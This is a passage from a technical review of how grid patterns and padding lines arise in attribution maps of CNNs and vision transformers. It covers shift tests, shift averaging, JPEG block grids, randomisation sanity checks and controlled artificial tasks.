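A blank image has no content, so any variation in its attribution map must come from the network or the attribution method. Away from the borders, each channel of a convolutional layer has the same value at every position, so its rectifier is either active at all of these positions or inactive at all of them. If the network averages its final feature maps, the gradient far from the borders must repeat exactly, with a period equal to the network's total stride.

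A 224-pixel image is too small for this test in ResNet-50 because padding can affect the gradient up to 426 pixels from the border. A blank image 1,024 pixels wide leaves a central strip of 172 pixels that padding doesn't affect, enough for five full periods. The network accepts this size because it averages its final maps whatever their width.

Three precautions are necessary:

- If the blank pixels have the value 0, only a method that does not multiply by the pixel value, such as the plain gradient, gives a usable map.
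- Every position in a max-pooling window holds the same value, so the software has to break the tie by some fixed rule, which can add a grid of its own. A trace of random noise in the image breaks the ties irregularly.
- A blank image opens different rectifiers from a photograph, so the test shows where a grid lies but not how strong it is in a photograph.

Alsallakh and colleagues used a related calculation without photographs or trained weights. They set every weight to 1 and computed the gradient of the summed final layer, which counts the routes from each pixel to the output. ResNets produced a checkerboard, but VGG-19 did not until they widened its pooling windows from 2 to 3. These counts show the pattern that the architecture alone would produce, and one can compare them with the trained network's phase means.

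### Lines along the borders

The border lines that padding causes do not repeat with any stride, so they are not a grid pattern, but the architecture determines where they can appear.

Alsallakh and colleagues traced how the lines grew in the traffic-light detector by averaging each layer's feature maps for an all-zero image. The first layer's average was constant, but its biases made it non-zero, so the zeros that the second layer added around it created a false edge. The second layer's average was constant except for a border one position wide, with lower values on the left and higher values on the other three sides. The border thickened with depth, and by the eighth layer the lines had begun to spread inwards.

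Averaging over many photographs at each position reveals the same lines. In the detector's averages over its test set, the lines appeared alongside broad bright areas. One filter responded mostly in the top half of the image and another mostly on the street, which reflects how road scenes look, but the lines resembled nothing in the scenes.

Border lines also distort phase means. A line in column 3 raises the mean for phase 3 in every image, so averaging over more images does not remove the effect. The borders should be cropped before averaging by phase.

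A line in an attribution map may still describe the network correctly. The detector gave a clearly visible traffic light a score of only 7% when it lay in an affected band, but a high score when the team moved the scene up or down. Replacing the zeros with mirrored values from the feature map and retraining the detector raised its average precision from 49.6% to 57.0% at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5. In this detector, the lines reflected a sensitivity that came from the architecture and affected detection.

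Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, came across the same effect in a network that predicts the activity of mouse visual cortex from video. They sampled 2,000 units from each layer and grouped them by their responses to moving patterns. In the eighth layer, one group responded strongly to everything, with no preference for any pattern or direction. Neither mouse retina nor mouse cortex has a separate group like this.

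The units in this group came from the edges of the feature maps, where padding had raised their activity. When the team sampled only central units, the group disappeared, and so did a rise in activity over time that had looked like a property of the whole layer. They saw a similar group in a second model of visual cortex. They still kept the edge units in their main analysis because these units are part of how the network normally operates. That is sensible for describing the network, but it would be wrong to treat the group as a finding about vision.

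### Shifting the image

Phase averaging needs many images, but a shift test works on a single map. The test consists of moving the photograph by $d$ pixels, computing a new map, and comparing it with the old one. If the attribution to the dog's face reflects learned dependence, it should move with the face by $d$ pixels. A grid stays where it was, because the filters still start at the same corner of the input.

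In the one-row attribution map 2, 1, 2, 1, 6, 3, 2, 1, an object of strength 3 occupies the fifth and sixth pixels, the background has strength 1, and a grid doubles the score of every odd-numbered pixel. If the object moves one pixel to the right, the map becomes 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 6, 1. Shifting this map one pixel to the left, with the end wrapping around, gives 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 6, 1, 2. The object is back in its original place, but the doubled scores are now at the even-numbered pixels.

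The shift must be smaller than the total stride. A shift of 32 pixels in ResNet-50 moves the content by exactly one period of the coarsest grid, so after realignment the grid looks unchanged and seems to have moved with the content. Smaller shifts can have the same problem with finer grids. A shift of 8 pixels, for example, cannot reveal a grid with a period of 2, 4 or 8 pixels. A shift of 11 pixels is a good single choice for ResNet-50, because it moves the content at least a quarter of a period out of alignment with each of the five grids.

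The new pixels at the edge should come from a larger original photograph, because the network might respond to an added black strip. Taking two overlapping crops of the same size achieves this. Dividing each map by its running average before comparing them also helps. A smooth blob over the face looks much the same 11 pixels away, so without this step the two maps will correlate well whichever way one aligns them.

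When the photograph is shifted, the edges of the squares in a hard-edged Grad-CAM map stay at multiples of 32 pixels, while the values inside them change. The block edges in an occlusion map also stay in place, because the masks start from the same corner. Shifting the masks instead of the photograph shows whether those blocks come from the mask settings.

The shift test does not distinguish a method artefact from an architectural sensitivity, because both stay in place when the image shifts. It can also misclassify some learned patterns. Zero padding gives a network information about position, so it may have learned to use a cue only in one area, such as near the bottom left corner. If a shift moves the cue out of that area, the highlight can vanish instead of moving.

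The test is based on equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the map by the same amount. Crabbé and van der Schaar defined it formally and gave ways to measure it, as *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) prove that, for their version of relevance propagation, the relevance map moves exactly with the image if every layer's activations do and the class score stays the same.

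Trained networks rarely meet this condition. In Swin, a shift by one attention window is 7 units, but it becomes 3.5 units after the network merges units in 2×2 groups, and no feature map can reproduce half a unit exactly. In tests on a small Swin with shifts of whole windows, the activations drifted by about 0.07. The relevance maps before and after the shift still had a rank correlation of about 0.90, against 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map, and the correlation fell as the drift grew. A map that doesn't follow the image may therefore correctly reflect the network's own behaviour. The size of the mismatch also depends on the attribution method, because a function's gradient can change a lot when its values change only a little.

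### What an average over shifts computes

Averaging the original and realigned rows from the example gives 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 4.5, 1.5, 1.5. This cancels the grid pattern and leaves the object still three times as strong as its background. The method also works in general.

Let $T_d$ shift an image by $d$ pixels with the ends wrapping around, and let $P$ be the total stride. Suppose the gradient at pixel $j$ is a grid factor $a_{j \bmod P}$ times a content factor $c_j$ that moves with the image. After a shift of $d$ and realignment, the content factor is still $c_j$, but the grid factor is $a_{(j+d) \bmod P}$. As $d$ runs from 0 to $P-1$, each pixel meets every grid factor once:

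$$\frac{1}{P} \sum_{d=0}^{P-1} a_{(j+d) \bmod P} \; c_j = \bar a \, c_j.$$

The mean $\bar a$ is the same for all pixels, so no grid remains.

To see what the averaged map describes, define a new function that applies the network to all $P$ shifted versions of the image and averages the class scores:

$$\bar S(x) = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{d=0}^{P-1} S(T_d x).$$

A shift with wrapping only rearranges pixels, so its transpose is the shift back, $T_{-d}$. The chain rule then gives

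$$\nabla \bar S(x) = \frac{1}{P} \sum_{d=0}^{P-1} T_{-d} \, \nabla S(T_d x).$$

The right-hand side is the average of the realigned gradient maps, so it is the exact gradient of $\bar S$, which is a different function from $S$.

The grid also disappears when it does not simply multiply the content. If shifting by a full period $P$ leaves the network's score unchanged, then every shift leaves $\bar S$ unchanged, because a further shift only reorders the terms in the sum. $\bar S$ therefore cannot favour one phase over another.

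Averaging over shifts can hide a real property of the network. For example, a small network that adds up the even-numbered pixels of a row has the gradient 1, 0, 1, 0, which correctly shows that it does not use half the pixels. The average over two shifts is ½ everywhere, which correctly describes the averaged function, since that function uses all pixels equally, but misdescribes the original network.

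The identity requires signed gradients. If the software takes absolute values before averaging, the average is no longer the gradient of $\bar S$, but it is still useful for removing the grid. The identity also holds for gradient times input, because realignment returns the pixel values to their places, and for integrated gradients with a uniform baseline, because the baseline is the same after any shift. It generally does not hold for relevance propagation or Grad-CAM, although averaging can still even out their grids.

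### DAVE and the patches of vision transformers

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) applies the criterion to vision transformers. These networks cut the image into square patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, by multiplying its pixels by a fixed set of weights. In the networks tested, the patches are 16 pixels wide, so this step is a convolution of width 16 and stride 16. Each pixel is multiplied only by the weights for its position in the patch, which can produce a 16-pixel grid in the gradient.

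DAVE first simplifies the gradient. Wróbel and colleagues write each layer as a matrix $L(X)$ multiplying the input $X$, plus a constant, where $L(X)$ itself depends on $X$. The layer's derivative has one part from the input that $L(X)$ multiplies and another from the change in $L(X)$, and DAVE keeps only the first. For $f(x) = x \cdot x$, with the first factor as $L$, the full derivative at $x = 3$ is 6, while DAVE would keep 3. Multiplying 3 by the input gives 9, the actual output. In a transformer, DAVE holds the attention weights, the normalisation and the gates fixed during the backward pass.

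DAVE then computes this quantity for 50 versions of the image, altered using mirroring, rotations of up to 20 degrees, wrapped shifts of up to a tenth of the image, and random noise. It realigns the results, averages them, and multiplies the average by the original image. Because DAVE drops part of the gradient and uses other alterations besides shifts, its map is not the exact gradient of a shift-averaged network.

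A tenth of a 224-pixel image is about 22 pixels, so the shifts cover the 16-pixel period almost evenly. If all shifts between −22 and 22 pixels are equally likely, averaging over them leaves about 6% of the amplitude of a 16-pixel wave. It would leave about 22% for a 32-pixel wave, so DAVE's settings would need a wider range of shifts on a ResNet.

The table compares DAVE with the best of six other methods on ImageNet photographs. The mosaic test, GridPG, arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2×2 square and measures the share of positive attribution in the correct quarter. A uniform map would score 25%. The "grid" in GridPG refers to this mosaic, not the patches. The box test measures the share inside the object's bounding box.

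| Network | Mosaic, DAVE | Mosaic, best other | Box, DAVE | Box, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 60.2% | 58.4% | 78.6% | 80.8% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 63.5% | 55.5% | 82.2% | 79.6% |
| DeiT-III-B/16 | 65.8% | 53.8% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 51.3% | 50.0% | 83.4% | 82.3% |

Neither test measures a 16-pixel pattern, and both score the complete method, so they do not show what the averaging contributes. The evidence that the grid disappears consists of example images. In one series, the patch pattern is visible after the first step and largely gone after the averaging. Another example is a shift test. After the image was rotated 5 degrees and shifted 20 pixels across and 8 down, DAVE highlighted the same features as before, while two other methods did not.

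Results on B-cos transformers give indirect support. DAVE raised the mosaic score of a B-cos transformer with ordinary patches from 79.7% to 84.0%, but that of a version that begins with several convolutions only from 87.7% to 88.4%. One would expect a smaller gain if the convolutions had already weakened the patch grid, though the higher starting score also left less room for improvement.

Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid-like components contribute to the network's behaviour, but remove them because patterns that are nearly the same for every image help little in explaining a particular prediction. This is reasonable for a map meant to explain one prediction, but it removes information for someone who wants to know which pixels the network is sensitive to.

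*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tested the averaging step on its own, using a version of relevance propagation for ViT-B/16. Averaging over 50 altered versions of each image barely changed the share of attribution inside the object's outline, from 0.509 to 0.520, but raised the share of maps whose highest pixel lay on the object from 72.4% to 76.1%. The pixel-flipping score, a kind of deletion score where lower is better, worsened from 6.97 to 7.72.

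The results may be opposite because the averaged map describes something closer to an averaged network, while pixel flipping tests the original one. If the map omits the original network's uneven sensitivity, removing the pixels it ranks highest could have less effect on the output. The study did not test this explanation, and its averaging may also have blurred useful detail.

### Edges and cost

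Wrapping makes the mathematics exact but creates a seam where the left edge of the photograph meets the right. Overlapping crops avoid the seam, but some versions lose content at the edge. With shifts from 0 to 31 pixels, only 193 of the 224 columns appear in every version, and the averaged map is reliable only in those columns.

Averaging the realigned maps cancels a grid but only spreads out padding lines. These lines stay fixed relative to the border, so realignment moves each one to a different column for every shift. After 32 shifts, a line one pixel wide becomes a faint band 32 pixels wide. The band is less noticeable than the line but contains the same total attribution.

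A total stride of 32 means 32 shifts along each axis, or 1,024 versions of the image. In *Playing the Network Backward*, averaging 50 versions raised the time per image from 0.10 to 4.93 seconds, so 1,024 would take about 100 seconds.

Drawing shifts at random can save time. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) studies how averages of LRP attributions converge over independently drawn versions of an image, mainly versions with changed colour and lighting. With random shifts, the remaining grid shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of shifts, so 50 shifts leave about 14% of each wave.

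Regular shifts are more efficient against fine grids. Averaging four versions, with offsets of 0 and 1 along each axis, removes a 2-pixel grid completely. Averaging sixty-four versions, with offsets from 0 to 7, removes periods of 2, 4 and 8 pixels but leaves about 90% of a 32-pixel wave. Since the finest period is often the strongest in a gradient map, it makes sense to start with four versions and check the spectrum before computing more.

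### Grids that come from the files

Some grids are in the images themselves, such as the 8-pixel blocks of JPEG files. Many JPEGs store colour at half resolution, so their colour blocks are 16 pixels wide. If the photographs enter the network uncropped and at their original size, the block edges lie at the same phases in every image. This violates the assumption behind phase averaging, and adding images makes the estimate more precise without correcting it. Dividing by the phase means could then erase something the network had learned, such as the compression traces that identified the real photographs in *Fake or JPEG?*.

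The shift test handles this case better. Shifting the decoded image moves the block edges along with the content, while a grid from a stride-8 layer stays in place. For the same reason, averaging over shifts removes the network's grid and keeps the blocks. Two further tests give independent evidence, and the table shows what to expect from all four.

| Test of an 8-pixel pattern | Grid from a stride-8 layer | Learned dependence on JPEG blocks |
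|---|---|---|
| Average by phase over aligned JPEG files | Uneven phase means | Uneven phase means |
| Shift the decoded image by 3 pixels | Stays in place | Moves by 3 pixels |
| Enlarge the decoded image by 25% | Period stays at 8 pixels | Period becomes 10 pixels |
| Use images that were never compressed | Remains | Disappears |

The danger is smaller in ordinary classification, because photographs are usually resized and cropped before they reach the network. For example, reducing a photograph from 500 to 256 pixels shrinks the blocks to about 4.1 pixels, and cropping shifts their edges by different amounts in different images. The danger is greater for detectors of generated or edited images, because their designers often avoid resizing so that fine traces survive.

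The two causes can also combine. If the block edges in a detector's training images were all at one phase, its strided filters may detect them only at that phase. Shifting the compressed image by 3 pixels would then make the pattern fade rather than stay in place or move with the image. To check for this, one can shift the uncompressed image first and then compress it, which puts the new block edges back at the phase used in training. If the pattern returns, the network has learned to use the blocks, but its strides limit where it can detect them.

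## Comparing with untrained networks and with tasks whose answer is known

A pattern that stays in place as the photograph moves usually comes from the network's design or the attribution method, but training may still have strengthened or weakened it. An untrained copy of the network has the same strides and padding, so its maps show how much of the pattern appears without learning. Another control is an artificial task in which the experimenter chooses the pixels that determine the label, and so knows where the useful information is.

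### The randomisation tests of 2018

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined how attribution maps change when a network loses what it has learned. In cascading randomisation, they replaced the weights of the output layer with random values, then those of the layer below, and so on down to the first layer, computing a new map after each step. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of them, which a network can do only by memorising the images.

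The tests used an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every rectifier during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random.

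The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the old and new scores stayed high. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same fall for integrated gradients after randomising only the last layer.

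Even methods that pass can leave a recognisable picture. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, ends up resembling a noisy edge detector instead of pure noise. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a simple network that shows why. It has one 3×3 filter, a rectifier and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the weights that connect that pixel to active rectifiers.

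Suppose a single row of pixels, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, is passed through the arbitrary filter (2, −1, −2) with stride 1 and then through rectifiers. In the uniform areas the filter's output is −1 or 0, so the rectifiers output 0. Only the two windows across the edge are active. The gradient at the eight pixels is 0, 0, 2, 1, −3, −2, 0, 0, so the map marks the edge even though the filter is untrained.

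A larger stride adds a grid to the attribution map. Where a random filter is active over a uniform area, a stride of 2 makes the gradient alternate between the filter's two phase sums. An untrained network can therefore produce both the outline of the dog and a regular grid.

### Problems with measuring similarity

Many randomisation tests compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM). For two small patches from the same place in the two maps, with means $m_1$ and $m_2$, variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, and covariance $c$, it is

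$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{\epsilon_1 + 2 m_1 m_2}{\epsilon_1 + m_1^2 + m_2^2} \cdot \frac{\epsilon_2 + 2c}{\epsilon_2 + v_1 + v_2},$$

where $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are constants that depend on the range of the scores. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that noise does extremely well on this measure. Two independent noise maps have zero covariance, so their SSIM is close to zero, and a method that returned random numbers would pass easily. Gradients in deep networks with rectifiers resemble noise, which helps gradient methods to pass.

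Smooth maps may have the opposite problem. Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM passed, but in the Inception network its SSIM scores were among the highest, alongside those of guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM enlarges a small map, which makes neighbouring pixels alike and may explain the high scores.

A low score can also hide a shared grid. Suppose two maps have equal means and contain the same grid, with variance $g$, plus unrelated content with variance $n$. If the constants are negligible, the formula reduces to

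$$\mathrm{SSIM} \approx \frac{g}{g+n}.$$

A grid that makes up a fifth of the variance of both maps gives a score of only 0.2, which most readers would take as a clear change.

The task affects the result too. On handwritten digits with a black background of value 0, gradient times input gives the background a score of 0 whatever the weights are, so the outline of the digit always remains in the map. Binder and colleagues report that *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that some methods seem to fail because of the chosen task, not because they ignore the weights.

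Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They blurred the 30 regions with the highest attribution and measured the fall in the network's output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient methods, although they did worse than those methods in the randomisation test. The occlusion test may be biased towards guided backpropagation, however, because blurring changes a photograph most at its edges, which guided backpropagation also highlights.

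They conclude that the similarity score can show whether randomisation has an effect, but cannot rank the methods that pass. In a test in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), for example, randomising all the weights of a simple network made the maps of every method compared break down completely, so all of them passed.

### Why the order of randomisation matters

Cascading randomisation leaves the lower layers trained until late in the test. If those layers do not respond to a uniform lake or lawn, the random layers above them cannot make the output depend on it. When Binder and colleagues randomised all but the first twelve layers of a VGG-16, the relevance maps of a golf photograph still highlighted the ball and flagstick and gave the grass little relevance.

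Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues considered two groups of inputs to a unit, with every activation in one group at least $K$ times as large as any in the other, and gave the inputs random weights with mean zero. For groups of equal size and $K = 10$, their theorem implies that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total contribution is larger at most about 3% of the time. A map that stays partly the same may therefore describe the partly randomised network correctly.

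Shortcut connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution in the last group of a ResNet-34, the new class scores correlated strongly with the original ones and the relevance map barely changed, because the signal through the shortcut bypassed the random weights.

The order is particularly awkward for grids because the cascade reaches ResNet-50's first convolution last, and that layer can put a 2-pixel grid into the gradient. Until then, the test does not show whether the grid depends on the layer's trained weights. Randomising only the first convolution tests this directly, although the layers above then receive unfamiliar input. To study a grid with a period of 8 pixels, one should randomise both the main path and the shortcut at the start of group 2.

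Binder and colleagues suggest measuring change only at the inputs to which the network responds, and leaving out whatever passes through the shortcuts, but they concede that these changes are hard to define for networks in general. Hedström and colleagues (2024) proposed two other revisions. One averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image before the comparison, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The other drops similarity and uses the histogram of the map's scores to measure how much more complex the map becomes after full randomisation. Neither is designed to find a grid. Averaging over noise leaves a fixed grid in place, and a histogram doesn't record positions, so the rows 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, 2, 1, 1 have the same histogram.

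The original test is still common, but people sometimes overinterpret its results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) takes low similarity after cascading randomisation as a sign that its network uses the highlighted regions, but low similarity shows only that the map depends on the weights. Ahmed and Syfullah's study of hand signs combines the same test with deletion and insertion scores, which is better because those scores test whether the highlighted region affects the output.

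### A reference distribution for a grid

A single random network is a poor control because random filters vary so much. Suppose a filter with stride 2 has three independent normal weights with mean zero and equal variance. The phase sum is $w_0 + w_2$ for even-numbered pixels and $w_1$ for odd-numbered pixels. The ratio of the even sum to the odd sum, in absolute value, has a median of 1.4, but it exceeds 3.4 in a quarter of such filters and 18 in one in twenty. In 39% of them, the odd sum is larger in absolute value. A full network combines many filters, so its imbalance should vary less, but a single comparison could still mislead.

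It is better to build a distribution from many initialisations. Choose a statistic $T$ before looking at the results, such as the map's amplitude at 7 cycles across the image divided by its mean score. Compute $T$ for the trained network and for $N$ untrained copies, with the same photographs and attribution settings. If $b$ of the untrained copies have a value at least as large as the trained one, the probability of such a large value under random initialisation is about

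$$p = \frac{b + 1}{N + 1}.$$

If the trained network's value is above those of all 99 untrained copies, $p = 0.01$. A value below all 99 suggests that training has evened out the grid. One should record the grid's phase as well as its amplitude, since training could move the strongest response to another pixel position without changing the amplitude.

The statistic for detecting a grid should use the absolute values of the scores. Random weights can reverse the sign of a gradient without moving the positions where it is large, so averaging signed maps from many networks could cancel a grid present in all of them.

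The choice of random weights is part of the control. Adebayo and colleagues obtained the same results with normal and uniform random weights, but their measures did not isolate grids. Using the network's usual initialisation shows what the architecture does before training. Shuffling the trained weights within each filter keeps their values and changes only their arrangement. For example, the filter (1, 2, 1) with stride 2 has equal phase sums, but its other two arrangements, (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), have sums of 3 and 1. If the trained network has a weaker grid than nearly all shuffled copies, its weights are arranged in an unusually balanced way.

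Networks like ResNet-50 also store average activations for their normalisation layers. These averages were computed with the trained weights, and using them with random weights can make the signal vanish or explode. Recomputing them for each untrained copy avoids this.

The same method can find unusual places in a map, such as the warm region over the dog's face. But a 224×224 map has 50,176 pixels, so a purely random map would have about 500 pixels above their own 1% thresholds. It is safer to scale each pixel by its mean and spread over the untrained maps, and record the largest scaled value in each map. If the face region exceeds this maximum for nearly all the untrained maps, it is very unlikely to come from the architecture alone. The ripple on the same face may still lie well inside its reference distribution.

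Networks trained on shuffled labels can also serve as a reference, though each requires a full training run. If a strong grid appears in their attribution maps but not in those of untrained networks, training produced it even though the labels had no real link to the images.

### Two mistakes in reading the result

A grid that remains after randomisation can still be accurate. For example, a 1×1 filter with stride 2 leaves gaps in the gradient that remain after every randomisation and correctly show which inputs the layer does not use. Adebayo and colleagues accept that a map independent of the weights may still contain information about the architecture.

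The opposite mistake is to conclude that a map has no grid because it changed. Suppose the trained network gives the row 2, 1, 2, 1, 6, 3, 2, 1 and an untrained one gives 6, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. The strong region has moved, and the two rows have an ordinary correlation of −0.03 and a rank correlation of 0.11, so the method passes by either measure. But in both rows the even-numbered pixels have a mean of 3 and the odd-numbered pixels a mean of 1.5, so the grid is the same.

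### An artificial task with one decisive square

Landt-Hayen and colleagues designed a task in which they knew which part of the image separated the classes. Each image was 100×100 pixels, with a square on the left and another on the right. The right square always had the value 1. The left square had the value 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, so only the left square distinguished the classes. They added random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to every image. They also added vertical strips of missing values, with a narrow gap, to imitate land between oceans. They used 400 images for training and 100 for validation.

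Landt-Hayen and colleagues trained three kinds of network to output 1 or −1. The first was fully connected, with a separate weight from every valid pixel to every hidden unit, and the second was convolutional. The third was an echo state network, which reads an image piece by piece, keeps a fading memory of earlier pieces, and trains only its output weights, leaving the rest random. Some versions of the first two had L1 regularisation, a penalty on weight sizes that drives many weights towards zero. They then averaged the relevance maps for the first class, which they had computed with a rule that counts only positive contributions.

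| Network | Relevance on both squares | Left square's share of that | Validation error (mean squared) | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, no penalty | 7% | 48% | 0.053 | 19,205 |
| Fully connected, L1 penalty | 92% | 100% | 0.002 | 19,205 |
| Convolutional, L1 penalty | 40% | 98% | 0.008 | 2,223 |
| Echo state, fed in pieces | 7% | 50% | 0.180 | 301 |

All four networks classified every image correctly. The regularised convolutional network found the decisive square, since almost none of the relevance on the two squares fell on the other square, on the right. But 60% of its relevance lay outside both squares, and only the convolutional networks' maps contained square patches.

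The even split in the unregularised fully connected network is not necessarily an error. A network could compute the left value plus the right value minus 1, which gives 1 for the first class and −1 for the second. It would depend on both squares equally, even though the right one never changes in the data. Knowing which pixels are useful for the task is therefore not enough to tell which pixels a particular network uses.

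In a real example, networks had to distinguish El Niño from its cold counterpart, La Niña, using monthly sea-temperature maps from 1880 to 2021 on a grid of 89×180 points. The label came from temperatures in one region of the tropical Pacific. With regularisation, the attribution maps of the fully connected and convolutional networks showed relevance only in that region. Without it, repeated training of the same fully connected network produced two different solutions. One concentrated on the Pacific region, while the other separated the classes using only temperatures elsewhere. A map with no relevance in the "correct" region could therefore accurately show what the network used.

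The echo state network produced artefacts of a different shape. Its maps had horizontal stripes when it read the artificial images column by column, and vertical stripes when it read them row by row. The images themselves contained no stripes, so Landt-Hayen and colleagues attributed those in the maps to the random input weights. Relevance was also concentrated in the narrow gap, because it was spread over few valid pixels in the columns there. In the sea-temperature maps, the same effect put the highest relevance between South Africa and Antarctica, which a climate researcher might have mistaken for a distant link to El Niño.

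Both artefacts disappeared when they shuffled the valid pixels once and fed them to the network in pieces of equal size. The shuffling may have hidden the stripes more than removed them, because the network still applies the same input weights to every piece. The pixels that share a weight are now scattered across the map, so their common pattern looks like noise.

### Shared weights or stride?

Landt-Hayen and colleagues attribute the square patches to shared weights, meaning that the same filter is used at every position. Their experiment varied neither the sharing nor the stride, so it cannot separate their effects, but a small calculation can do so.

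Take a uniform row of nine pixels with value 1 and a shared filter (1, 2, 1) with stride 3. If the three windows have relevance 4, 8 and 4, the positive-contribution rule gives

$$1, 2, 1, \quad 2, 4, 2, \quad 1, 2, 1.$$

Now give each window its own filter: (1, 2, 1), (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). The result is

$$1, 2, 1, \quad 4, 2, 2, \quad 1, 1, 2.$$

The total still changes from 4 to 8 to 4 at the same borders, so patches appear even without a shared filter, though the pattern inside them no longer repeats. With the shared filter and a stride of 1, a constant relevance of 4 per window gives every pixel away from the edge a total of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so sharing alone produces no patches here. The spacing of the windows determines where the patches lie, and sharing the filter makes the pattern inside them repeat.

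Whether this applies to the published network depends on its filters. The paper does not give their size, and the 3×3 filter with stride 3 in its appendix only illustrates how to prepare the data. However, the published total of 2,223 parameters matches a network with two 10×10 filters and a stride of 10. These filters have 202 parameters including biases, and they turn a 100×100 image into 200 values. Ten hidden units connected to these values have 2,010 parameters, and one output unit has 11. Other designs could have the same total, but if this one is right, the windows tile the image without overlap and the patches should be 10 pixels wide.

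Weight sharing would still explain part of the gap between 40% and 92%. The fully connected network can set the weight of each useless pixel to zero separately. A convolutional network can ignore a whole window, but where a window lies partly inside the decisive square, it cannot zero the filter weights for the pixels outside the square without changing the filter everywhere else. For example, a square 20 pixels wide that starts 5 pixels into a 10-pixel window in each direction touches nine windows. These cover 900 pixels, of which only 400 lie inside the square. Stride and weight sharing together cause relevance to spill over the square's edge.

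This also makes "artefact" too strong a word for the patches. If the windows do not overlap and each has its own weight in the next layer, the network's sensitivity can change abruptly from one window to the next. The patches may then show that sensitivity accurately, even though they misrepresent the task.

To settle the matter, one could train the same network with stride 1, and another with stride 10 but separate weights for each window. If the calculation is right, the patches should disappear in the first network and remain in the second.

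### Disconnecting parts of the image

Many benchmarks check attribution against the objects in a picture. BIFOLD's *Benchmarking neural network explanations* describes CLEVR-XAI, which has 10,000 images and 140,000 questions about the objects in them. The simple questions concern a single object, so the attribution should fall on that object. Relevance propagation was among the best of the eleven methods compared, though one of its inventors works at the institute that produced the comparison. But a trained network might answer a question using a cue outside the object, and a correct map would then score lower.

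Rao and colleagues (2022) introduced benchmarks that remove this uncertainty by controlling which parts of an image can affect an output. Suppose four photographs form a 2×2 mosaic, a separate copy of the network processes each quarter, and the class score uses only the output of the top-left copy. The other three quarters then have no effect on the score, however the network was trained, so any attribution there is an artefact of the attribution method.

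The plain gradient is exactly zero in the disconnected quarters, but Grad-CAM can assign attribution to them. Suppose the software joins the four feature maps into one, with one position per quarter and an activation of 1 at each. If the gradients are 4, 0, 0 and 0, Grad-CAM averages them to a single weight of 1 and multiplies every activation by it. The resulting map is 1, 1, 1, 1, so 75% of the attribution falls in the disconnected quarters.

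A mosaic reveals large errors, but not blocks inside the connected quarter. To detect these, one can put a fixed mask in front of the network that sets every pixel outside a circle to zero. The circle cuts through grid cells, so an enlarged Grad-CAM map will spill past the circle's edge in the shape of the cells or of the interpolation between them. The gradient with respect to the original image will be exactly zero outside the circle, but it can still have a grid inside, where the mask does not help.

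### Crossing the architecture with the task

In the task used by Landt-Hayen and colleagues, the area that determined the answer was a square, so a perfect attribution map would also have contained a square. A stronger experiment would vary the shape of that area and the network architecture independently.

One network could have two convolutions with 3×3 filters and stride 2, for a total stride of 4. The other would use the same filters with stride 1 and blur each convolution's output with (1, 2, 1) along both axes before subsampling it. Both should end in a fully connected layer, because averaging the final maps discards most information about position.

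The images would be 100×100 pixels of independent noise, with a small change in brightness that depends on the class. In one task, the change covers a broad round patch with soft edges. In the other, it covers squares 5 pixels wide that repeat every 10 pixels. The learned pattern for the squares has its main peak at 10 cycles across the image, while the network's 4-pixel grid has its main peak at 25 cycles. Neither the pattern nor the grid can produce the other's peak. The twin's two blurs pass about 59% of the amplitude of a 10-pixel wave, so the twin can learn the squares too.

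| Network and useful area | Regular pattern in the map | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Strided, round patch | 25 cycles | The architecture or the attribution method makes the grid, because the task contains none |
| Strided, repeated squares | 10 cycles, perhaps with 25 | The 10-cycle peak is learned. If only the 25-cycle peak appears, the grid hides the learned pattern or the network did not learn it |
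| Blurred, round patch | None | The control works. Regular blocks here point to the attribution method or the display |
| Blurred, repeated squares | 10 cycles only | The method can show learned squares. If they are missing, the method is too coarse or the network did not learn them |

Each combination needs several training runs, because the same network can learn a different solution each time. The pixels outside the useful area are pure noise, so high accuracy on new images would show that a network had learned to use that area.

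The strided network trained on squares may also have peaks at 15 and 35 cycles, the difference and sum of 10 and 25. Neither the task nor the grid produces these frequencies alone. They appear when the grid multiplies the learned pattern, which means the network has learned the squares but responds more strongly to some of their pixels than to others.

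## Testing whether the network itself responds unevenly

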